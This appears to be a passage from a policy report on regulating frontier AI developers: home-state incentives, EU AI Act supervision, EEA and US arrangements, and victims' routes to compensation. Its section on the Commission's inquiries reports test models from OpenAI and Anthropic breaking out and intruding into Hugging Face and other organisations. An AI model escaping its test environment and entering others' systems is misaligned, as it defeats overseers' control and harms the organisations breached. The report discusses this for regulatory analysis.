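A home state could fail the test of willingness because developers deliberately settle in countries that will not act against them. The bank BCCI did this, with its seats in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the fullest discussion of the problem for AI in *AI regulation*. They point out that digital businesses can move at little cost, since they can serve customers from anywhere and have few assets that authorities could seize. Google, for instance, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and so avoided liability in the EU while Europeans used the service. An AI developer could choose where to train a model in the same way.

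Even so, Lancieri and colleagues call this kind of evasion "a relatively rare scenario". One reason is that large jurisdictions can apply their rules to foreign companies, which removes much of the benefit of leaving. The EU's AI Act does this for systems that affect people in the EU. "Relatively rare" is an informed judgement, because they rely on examples from copyright, competition law, data protection and cloud computing and do not count how many AI companies have moved.

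The locations of the leading developers fit that judgement. Most are based in the United States or China, which also have the largest pools of capital, engineers and customers. Anthropic is a Delaware company headquartered in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Companies more often try to change the rules where they already are. Lancieri and colleagues describe how technology companies pressed California's governor to veto a 2024 bill on AI safeguards, and how European companies shaped the drafting of the AI Act. They also describe how Ireland presented itself as a low-tax, low-regulation place within the EU. As more technology companies arrived and hired well-paid staff, Ireland had more reason to accommodate them, while other EU countries bore the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched Ireland's incentives.

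A small state's ability to regulate a global AI developer is much better judged by how its government behaves once the company has become one of its largest taxpayers than by how strict its law was when the company arrived. Warning signs include exemptions granted at the company's request and ministers who speak for it abroad.

### Austria's letter

In June 2026, after US export controls had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. He proposed exploring "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", according to *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pröll offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable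 values. He did not say how the move could happen and acknowledged that people would doubt it, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* described the Commission as unlikely to act on the letter and Anthropic as unlikely to accept.

Pröll proposed a European home rather than an Austrian one, but under EU company law, even a company that uses the special European legal form registers in one member state. Somebody would still have to choose a country, and the letter left open whose treasury would back the company.

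Suppose Anthropic were based in Austria, which has about 9.2 million residents, a GDP of roughly €500 billion and a federal government that spends roughly €120 billion a year. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at the end of the first day at about $1.75 trillion, around three times Austria's GDP. That valuation does not establish that the company could pay for its own accidents.

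Market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect. It is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and the price depends on the profits that investors expect. An accident big enough to bankrupt the company would also drive away customers and might lead governments to shut its models down, so its market value would collapse when victims needed compensation. The company also cannot spend its market value directly, and if it sold new shares to raise money, it could do so only at the price after the accident. Existing shareholders would not have to cover unpaid claims, because they can lose no more than they invested.

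The figure can also change sharply within a day. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026) reported that the company was worth more than $2 trillion at one point in the same session. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a loss of about $250 billion in value within hours. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave a far lower total at the same closing price, so the reports must have counted different numbers of shares.

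Cash is a better measure, and few developers could pay victims as much as Anthropic could. At the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks that held more cash, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the amount at $131 billion, about what Austria's federal government spends in a year.

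Other creditors would want the same money. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and Mills put the figure at $750 billion. Some of those contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use quickly. Missing some payments could also trigger defaults on other agreements. If courts awarded victims $100 billion, suppliers claimed only a quarter of the $800 billion, and everyone ranked equally, the $131 billion, if still unspent, would pay about 44 cents on the dollar. The Icesave savers avoided sharing equally with other creditors only because Iceland's emergency law put them first.

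Austria could cover the gap in the invented example. The table also shows what the gap would mean for the EU as a whole, which has about 450 million residents.

| A gap of €14 billion | Invented state | Austria | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | 47% | about 3% | less than 0.1% |
| Per resident | €35,000 | about €1,500 | about €31 |

The EU column applies only if the member states agree to share the gap. A developer of Anthropic's size could do far more than €20 billion of harm. Austria's limit would be about €110 billion, nearly a full year of federal spending, if it were set at the €12,000 per resident that Icelanders refused to guarantee. Above some level of harm, even the largest home state fails the test of payment. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". For harm on that scale, only the questions about supervision matter.

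### Where the banking comparison fails

A bank's supervisor can calculate the sum at risk in advance because deposits are known debts and deposit insurance covers them only up to a cap. For AI, the harm in the formula has to be estimated and has no upper limit, so a government should test several values, including some it finds implausible.

AI harm is also harder to trace. A saver can prove a claim with an account statement, but a hospital whose computers fail after an attack must show which AI system the attacker used and how much it contributed compared with the attacker's skill and the hospital's outdated software. The developer may hold the only records. AI-assisted fraud may take a few hundred euros from each of a million people, most of whom will never sue or even learn that AI was involved. Court claims can therefore be much smaller than the total harm, and a home state that plans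 only for those claims will underestimate the harm its developer does abroad.

Many of the injured, like the patients in that hospital, will never have been customers of the developer, and its customers may compete with them for the same assets. According to Sellers, Anthropic has promised to cover some of its customers' losses without an upper limit, so a disaster could bring claims from both groups at once.

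When a supervisor closes a bank, the bank can't take new deposits, so the total deposits are fixed. Closing an AI developer may not stop the harm, because anyone who has stolen or lawfully downloaded a copy of its model can keep using it. The home state could face new claims years after shutting the company down and spending its remaining assets.

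## Finding the authority that supervises the developer

A government can apply its law to an AI developer that is established in its country or sells its model there, so an official looking for the supervising authority needs to know where the company is established and where it sells. The country of establishment can inspect the company directly, while a country of sale can shut it out of the market if it ignores the conditions for selling there.

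The company named in a website's terms of service may be only a local sales company. The official needs to find the company that trains the model and can alter or withdraw it. The next step is to list the countries where people can buy the model, including as part of other firms' products, and check whether each country's law applies to sellers established abroad and who enforces it.

The place where the harm happens does not determine which authority supervises the developer. In the hospital network example, the attacker lived in a second country and the hospitals were in a third. If the developer does not sell its model in the third country, that country's AI rules may not apply to the company, although its criminal law still covers the attack.

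The EU has gone furthest in regulating developers on the basis that they sell there. The table shows the position in December 2026 for a developer whose model is on the EU market.

| Developer's home | Who supervises the model for the EU | What the home authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU member state | European Commission | supervise some products built on the model, and help the Commission with inspections |
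| Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway | European Commission, until the EU's AI Act enters the EEA Agreement; undecided after that | whatever national law allows |
| Switzerland, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates | European Commission | apply general laws such as those on privacy |
| United States | European Commission | restrict exports, and test models whose developers agree to it |

### The EU's rules for models

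The AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task, and an AI system, which is a product such as a chatbot built on a model. The rules for models apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. The rules for AI systems also cover foreign companies whose system's output people use in the EU, even if they never sold the system there. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as the EU amended it in July 2026.

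The EU's rules for AI models don't apply to a developer that keeps its model off the EU market, even if someone elsewhere uses the model to attack a European hospital.

Every model developer must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its computers against intruders. They must also notify the Commission of such a model, but they don't need the Commission's permission to release it.

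These rules cover only risks "at Union level". Even when the Commission supervises a developer on behalf of the EU's 450 million people, the rules give it no duty to protect a hospital in Brazil.

Before selling in the EU, a developer based elsewhere must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written agreement. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the authorities, who may contact it instead of the developer. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission why. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

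This gives officials a contact in the EU, but it doesn't help victims collect compensation, because the Act does not require the representative to hold any money to cover the developer's fines or debts.

### What the Commission can do

Only the Commission can enforce the model rules. It has been able to do so since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. National authorities can ask it to act but cannot open a case about a model themselves. The Commission's AI Office carries out the enforcement.

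The Commission can ask the developer for documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply with these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can face the same fine for refusing documents, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

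The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates models and fines developers. Evaluators may examine a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it, with as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds at first sight that the developer has broken the Act and sees a risk of serious damage. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

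On paper this is close to the access that a home supervisor needs. But a withdrawal covers only the EU market, so it doesn't stop a user elsewhere from using the model to attack European targets. The highest fine for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion, which is a strong deterrent against careless paperwork but small compared with the harm from an accident that does €20 billion of damage.

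The AI Office is also short of staff. In June 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. The amended Act requires the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money, according to the European Parliament's summary. The office relies on outsiders, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from firms that build on a developer's model.

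### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first cases came before the Commission's powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own tests had led to break-ins at three organisations. On 31 July Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

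Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies but said on 14 October that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

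The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation in the EU. By 6 December it had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter expected proceedings in December or January.

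The Commission may not be able to fine anyone for these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no power over what happened.

That reading is open to doubt. Article 55 lists a model's development among the sources of systemic risk that a developer must assess and reduce, which would make little sense if the law covered nothing before release. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market, so the Commission should find out which of the models were already on sale in the EU when they escaped. A company might reply that it was testing a new version.

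Testing "in real world conditions" also falls outside the exemption, and a model inside another company's servers has certainly reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial run deliberately outside the laboratory, which is a poor description of an accidental escape. The argument about Article 55 looks like the Commission's best. If it fails in court, the EU will supervise models that are on sale but will have to rely on somebody else to supervise the laboratories.

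### When the home is an EU member

If Anthropic were based in Austria, it would not need a representative in the EU, and the Commission would still supervise its models. Austria's authority would have a smaller role than a bank's home supervisor had before the ECB took over.

The July 2026 amendments further reduced the powers of national authorities. The AI Office now also has exclusive powers over AI systems when the same company or group makes both the system and the underlying model, as with a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. The exceptions include systems used in critical infrastructure, in the administration of justice, and in products such as machinery and medical devices that already have their own EU safety rules. National authorities also supervise systems that other firms build on the developer's model.

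In all other matters, the home authority assists the AI Office. The office must notify it before inspecting premises on its territory and can ask it to carry out the inspection. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter the premises, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether it is necessary. An authority in any member state that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office must say within four months whether it will. An authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office for that information and should receive it within 30 days.

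Member states keep their powers over national security. It is doubtful that one could also fill the gap left by the research exemption with its own rules for tests before release, because, according to the Act's opening recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to.

This arrangement addresses the worry that a small home state will favour its largest taxpayer, because that state no longer supervises the developer. It does not change who bears the cost of an accident, just as the ECB's supervision of banks left deposit guarantees with national schemes.

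### Ireland and the privacy cases

EU legislators had a recent example of the alternative in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU establishment. Meta, Google, TikTok, LinkedIn and others have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for most of these services' users in Europe. OpenAI also came under the Irish authority when it set up a company there in 2024. The Italian authority, which had temporarily blocked ChatGPT the year before, passed its file to the Irish one.

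The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision. Authorities in the other countries can object, and if the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the matter by a vote that binds the lead authority. Bank supervisors had no such vote when Icesave failed in 2008. Since 2011 the European Banking Authority has been able to issue binding decisions in disputes between home and host supervisors.

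The Irish regulator was slow to decide cases. In December 2020 it issued its first decision against a large technology company, a fine of €450,000 for Twitter. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained in 2013 about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and the decision on those transfers came in 2023. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved.

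The drafts were also lenient in some of the largest cases. The Irish authority proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, and after the board's decision the fine was €225 million. It proposed stopping Facebook's transfers without a fine, and the board made it impose one of €1.2 billion. It had also accepted Meta's main legal argument for personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram, which the board rejected. When the board also told it to open a new investigation of Meta, the Irish authority sued the board and lost in January 2025.

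Ireland's Data Protection Commission has a defence against complaints that it is slow. It had about 30 staff in 2014 and more than 200 ten years later, so for some years it was still hiring while handling the hardest cases in Europe. Its former head, Helen Dixon, argued that decisions against companies with large legal teams have to survive in court, which requires slow and careful procedure. Much of the delay in the Schrems case came from litigation that went to the Court of Justice twice. When members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2021 to take Ireland to court, the commissioner responsible replied that he had no evidence of Ireland breaking the rules.

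By January 2025 the Irish authority had imposed €3.5 billion in fines, more than four times as much as any other authority, according to the law firm DLA Piper. It can also move quickly. In August 2024 it took X to the Irish High Court over the use of Europeans' posts to train the AI system Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice.

The €3.5 billion total is a weaker defence of Ireland than it looks, because the board's interventions in the WhatsApp and Facebook transfer cases added at least €1.375 billion of it, about two-fifths. With those interventions, the system as a whole still reached a stricter result than its lead supervisor wanted, so Ireland's example partly supports giving host states a vote.

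This record does not prove that Ireland went easy on the companies to keep their jobs and taxes. A large caseload and a cautious reading of the law would have produced much of the same record, and officials waiting in other countries could not have known which explanation was right. The EU has since adopted deadlines for cross-border privacy investigations, generally 12 to 15 months, which apply from 2027. For AI models, it chose a central supervisor from the start.

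### When the home is Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway

EU legislation binds these three states only after it enters the EEA Agreement, and the AI Act had not done so by late 2026. *The EU AI Act*, an August 2026 note by the law firm BAHR, reports that Norway missed its target of late summer 2026. The ministry hopes to send a bill to parliament in spring 2027, but negotiations over the EEA Agreement could delay it, and BAHR thinks the rules are unlikely to take effect in Norway before mid-2027. In November, the newest entry in *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, on the Norwegian legislation tracker Europalov, was a request for the Court of Justice to interpret the Act.

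Until the AI Act becomes part of the EEA Agreement, it treats Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as foreign countries. A developer in Reykjavik that sells its model in the EU must appoint a representative there and answer to the Commission, just like one in San Francisco. The Commission has no duty to protect users in Iceland, whose government has no say in the Commission's decisions.

Nobody has settled who will supervise that developer afterwards. EEA law usually avoids giving the Commission direct power over companies in these three states. In financial services, the negotiators gave the power to the EFTA Surveillance Authority instead. An adaptation text published by the Council of the EU adds that authority alongside the EU's securities supervisor, ESMA, "in case of persons established in an EFTA State", and sends appeals to the EFTA Court. In practice, ESMA's experts draft the decisions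 and the EFTA Surveillance Authority adopts them.

By contrast, the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, entered the EEA Agreement in July 2018, within two months after it began to apply in the EU. The three states' national authorities enforce it and sit on the European Data Protection Board without a vote.

The privacy model fits the AI Act poorly, because the Act gives supervision of AI models to the Commission and leaves national authorities little to enforce. The financial model seems more likely. Oddly, it would move the developer in Reykjavik from the Commission's supervision to that of a smaller body, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, when Iceland adopted the EU's rules. Much would depend on whether the AI Office drafted the decisions, since the Authority would have little reason to keep its own AI specialists for what might be a single company.

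The adaptation text, the list of changes that accompanies an EU law into the EEA Agreement, will determine which authority supervises the developer. EFTA's *Guidelines for Drafting Adaptation Texts for JCDs* (2025) list the EFTA Surveillance Authority's role among the points drafters may have to address. National preparations have gone further. In 2024 the Norwegian government asked DFØ, its agency for public management, to recommend who should enforce the AI Act in Norway, which led to *Governance structure for the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). That settles which authority supervises ordinary AI systems in Norway, but not which one supervises a frontier model.

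An official negotiating for a host state should ask to see the adaptation text before it is final and check whether it uses the word "established". If the text divides powers according to where a developer is established, the developer's choice of seat will determine which body supervises it.

### When the home is outside the EEA

At the beginning of 2026, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had no general AI law and no authority that could order a developer to withdraw a model solely because it was dangerous. Officials should check whether this has changed.

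Singapore publishes detailed frameworks for generative AI and AI agents, but they are voluntary. Its privacy law is binding and allows fines of up to 10% of a large company's turnover in Singapore. That may be trivial for a company whose customers are nearly all abroad, whereas the EU's 3% cap on fines applies to worldwide turnover.

The Swiss government decided in February 2025 not to pursue a general AI law modelled on the EU's. It planned to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, amend existing laws where necessary and publish a draft by the end of 2026. The convention deals mainly with public authorities and lets each country choose how to address private companies.

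The United Arab Emirates has had a minister for AI since 2017 and adopted a charter of principles in 2024. Dubai's financial free zone has binding rules for autonomous systems that process personal data, but they apply only within the zone. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi trains the Falcon models, so a supervisor there would be checking its own government's work.

The Commission supervises developers in all three countries if they sell in the EU. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, as saying that a US address does not put a laboratory out of the EU regulator's reach. The same goes for an address in Singapore. Outside the EU, however, the Commission cannot send inspectors into a building without the local government's consent, and it may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no property in the EU. Its strongest threat is to shut a developer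 out of a market of 450 million people.

### The United States as home

For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the home state is the United States. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report critical incidents to the state. A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

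On 12 June of the same month, the Commerce Department used compulsory export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and users abroad lost access to them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

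According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, the government worried that the models could break into computer systems. People abroad had reason to share this worry, and the withdrawal may have protected some of them. But American officials made the decision under a law meant to serve American security and foreign policy, and customers' governments had no part in it. The EU had spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed to share it only in June, according to The Next Web. Customers' governments also could not easily check the Americans' judgement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported.

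A small home state would probably err in the other direction. If it barred a developer with 5 million users at home and 295 million abroad from serving foreigners, the developer would lose more than 98% of its users and the government would lose most of the related tax revenue. The United States can switch off foreign access for three weeks because its developers have a huge market at home. The export controls are good evidence that a home government will use strong powers when it sees a danger to itself, but weak evidence of what it would do if the danger lay only abroad.

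A powerful home state can also protect its companies from foreign supervisors. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission has to weigh that risk as it decides whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

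## Claiming compensation from the developer

When a supervisor fines a developer, the money does not go to the people its AI system injured, so they have to claim compensation themselves. In the hospital example, one of them might be a patient who suffered lasting damage because the attack forced surgeons to cancel her operation. The attacker lives abroad and probably has little money. To get anything from the developer, she must find a court that will hear her case, prove that the developer is liable, and collect in a country where it keeps its assets.

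### Choosing a court

In the EU, the Brussels I Regulation determines which country's courts can hear a civil claim. Under Article 4 of the current version, Regulation 1215/2012, the patient can sue a developer in the member state where it has its seat. Article 7(2) also lets her sue where "the harmful event occurred". In 1976 the Court of Justice held that this means either the place of the damage or the place of the event that caused it, and that the claimant can choose. She can therefore sue in her own country.

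A court that has jurisdiction only because the damage happened in its country can rule only on that damage. After an attack on hospitals in five countries, the victims would need to bring either five sets of proceedings or one in the home state. Under a 2005 Court of Justice ruling, the home state's courts could not refuse the case on the ground that another country's courts would be more convenient. But a court system built for 400,000 residents might need many years to deal with thousands of foreign claims.

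The Lugano Convention of 2007 applies almost the same rules between the EU and Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. Liechtenstein is in the EEA but is not a party to the convention. If the developer is in Liechtenstein, Singapore or the United States, Article 6 of the Brussels I Regulation mostly leaves the choice of court to the national law of the country where the patient sues. Many countries accept claims about injuries on their territory, so she may well win a judgment there but be unable to get it enforced.

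A developer's terms of service may name a court or require arbitration (a private hearing whose result binds both sides). Such a clause binds only people who agreed to it, and the patient did not. It also does not bind most consumers in the EU. They can sue in their own country if the developer directs its business there, even if it is based outside the EU, and under Article 19 a clause agreed before the dispute arose generally has no effect. Business customers lack this protection, so a hospital that subscribed to the developer's service might have to bring its own claim in the developer's home state.

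Arbitration can be a good option for a business because about 170 countries, including Liechtenstein, Singapore and Malta, have agreed under the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce arbitration awards. No treaty on court judgments covers nearly as many countries.

### Which country's law applies

The court must then decide which country's law governs the claim. Courts in every EU state except Denmark decide this under the Rome II Regulation (864/2007), even when the developer is based outside the EU.

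Under the general rule in Article 4 for injuries outside a contract, the court applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the developer made its decisions or where indirect consequences follow. If a patient dies in one country and her daughter lives in another, the daughter's loss counts as an indirect consequence, so the law of the country where the patient died also governs the daughter's claim. If the victim and the defendant live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court can also apply another country's law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with that country.

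Article 5 has a separate sequence for damage caused by products:

1. the law of the country where the injured person habitually lives, if the developer or a distributor marketed the product there;
2. failing that, the law of the country of acquisition, on the same condition;
3. failing that, the law of the country where the damage occurred, again on that condition.

A developer can rely on the law of its own country instead if it could not reasonably have foreseen the marketing of its product in the country concerned. The two exceptions in Article 4 also apply. Some EU states, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, use a 1973 Hague convention on product liability in place of Article 5.

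If the developer sells in the patient's country, that country's law applies. If it doesn't, the law of the country where the attacker acquired the system could apply under Article 5 of Rome II, even though the patient has no connection with that country. Rome II does not define "product", so a court might decide that an online AI service is not a product and apply the law of the patient's country under Article 4.

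Money lost online has no obvious location. In *Wunner*, a 2026 case about an Austrian who lost money gambling on a foreign website, the Court of Justice ruled that the loss occurred in the country where the player habitually lives, according to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies applicable law for online gambling torts*. Victims of AI-assisted fraud could argue that the same reasoning applies to them, although a court might limit it to gambling.

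A small home state therefore gains little by passing a liability law that favours its developer, because if the state is in the EU, even its own courts would usually apply the victim's law. Its safety rules still matter somewhat, because Article 17 requires courts to take account of the rules in force where the defendant acted. A developer could cite lenient rules at home as evidence that it behaved reasonably.

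### Proving a defect under the new EU directive

Under ordinary liability, the patient would have to show that the developer was at fault. Product liability requires only a defect, and the EU has just extended it to software. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but an older model can count as a new product after a substantial update or through its own continued learning.

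The final text from the Council of the EU allows claims against the product's manufacturer and the manufacturer of a defective component, such as a model built into somebody else's software. Each is liable for the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable if it does not name its own supplier or a liable company in the EU within a month of being asked.

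Victims can probably also sue the representative that a non-EU developer appoints under the AI Act, though it may have no money. A developer in Austria or Malta has no importer or representative, so its victims can have fewer defendants to sue than victims of a developer in San Francisco. The legislators evidently thought that a manufacturer inside the EU would be easy enough to reach, which is true for serving court papers but not for collecting billions in compensation.

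The directive also compensates only some losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | yes |
| Private property | yes, except the defective product itself |
| Private data that the product destroys or corrupts | yes |
| Property used only for professional purposes | no |
| A company's or hospital's own losses | no, because only natural persons can claim |
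| Money lost to fraud or to a mistaken AI agent | no, unless it results from a covered loss |

The patient could claim under the directive, but the hospital could not recover the cost of rebuilding its computers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is not liable under the directive for money the agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer.

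The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A home state's secrecy law would probably not protect a developer from that presumption. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to her injury, once she shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

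The claimant's hardest task is to show that a criminal's successful use of a system makes the system defective. A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the developer's liability, but that helps her only once she has proved a defect. Courts judge safety partly by "reasonably foreseeable use", and the recitals mention inattentive machine operators and children, who are quite unlike criminals attacking a hospital network. She could argue that the public is entitled to expect a powerful model to refuse to help with such an attack. She could also argue that the developer broke its duties under the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks, since breaking a mandatory safety requirement creates a presumption of defect. No court has yet decided whether those duties count as product safety requirements.

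The developer has two further defences that suit frontier AI unusually well. It is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could rule out claims over models that escape during tests, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time, whatever the company itself knew. States may remove this second defence for particular kinds of product.

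Under the directive, neither contracts nor national law can limit the developer's liability to an injured person. The 1985 directive let states set a cap of no less than 70 million ECU on a manufacturer's total liability for identical products. A cap at that minimum would have covered only a small part of the damage from a mass AI accident.

National parliaments have to write the directive into their own law before victims can rely on it fully against a company. Austria, which proposed Anthropic's move to Europe, was late. Five days before the deadline, its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

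The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of what the first directive leaves out. It would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, through disclosure of evidence and a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens asked for the proposal to be revived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, for the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act does not provide for compensation, so for now the hospital must rely on national fault law for its own losses.

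### Suing in the United States

American law matters to victims abroad because most of the leading developers are in the United States. Each US state has its own law of torts, the civil wrongs for which people can claim damages. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that the default is negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability, which applies even to a careful defendant, exists for abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in populated areas, but courts rarely add to the list.

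Product liability is stricter than negligence in many states. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, most courts did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide and treated its app as a product for that purpose. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Ryan Calo, a law professor Axios interviewed, thought courts were unlikely to impose strict liability if they saw AI as socially useful.

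The hospital patient would have to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonably weak and that an attack of this kind was foreseeable. Developers' public warnings about cyberattacks would help her show that it was foreseeable. States could still reach different conclusions, as they have on whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for claims but wants courts to strengthen it. Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model's behavior closely resembles a crime, a jury should be able to hear the case without further proof of what the developer did wrong. The paper also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that liability cannot replace regulation before release.

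Unlike courts in the EU, American courts can also dismiss foreign victims' claims because another country is a more suitable place to hear them. A federal judge did so in 1986 when Indian victims of the Bhopal gas leak sued Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the plant.

Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, would make claims easier in any state that adopted them. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make frontier models products and their developers manufacturers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability on the developer for any of the following:

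- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Both bills apply if someone accessed the model from within the state, even if the injury happened elsewhere. Read literally, they would let the patient sue in a state where the attacker had used the system, although American courts are often reluctant to apply a state's law to injuries abroad. Both also override clauses in terms of service that specify which court hears disputes. The bill on catastrophic harm also overrides arbitration clauses, but federal arbitration law would probably prevent that.

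### Enforcing the judgment in the home state

If the patient wins in her own country, an EU member state, but the developer does not pay and has no property there, she must ask a court or enforcement officer in another country to seize its assets. Most of those assets may be in the home state.

| Developer's home | Will it enforce a judgment from an EU country? |
|---|---|
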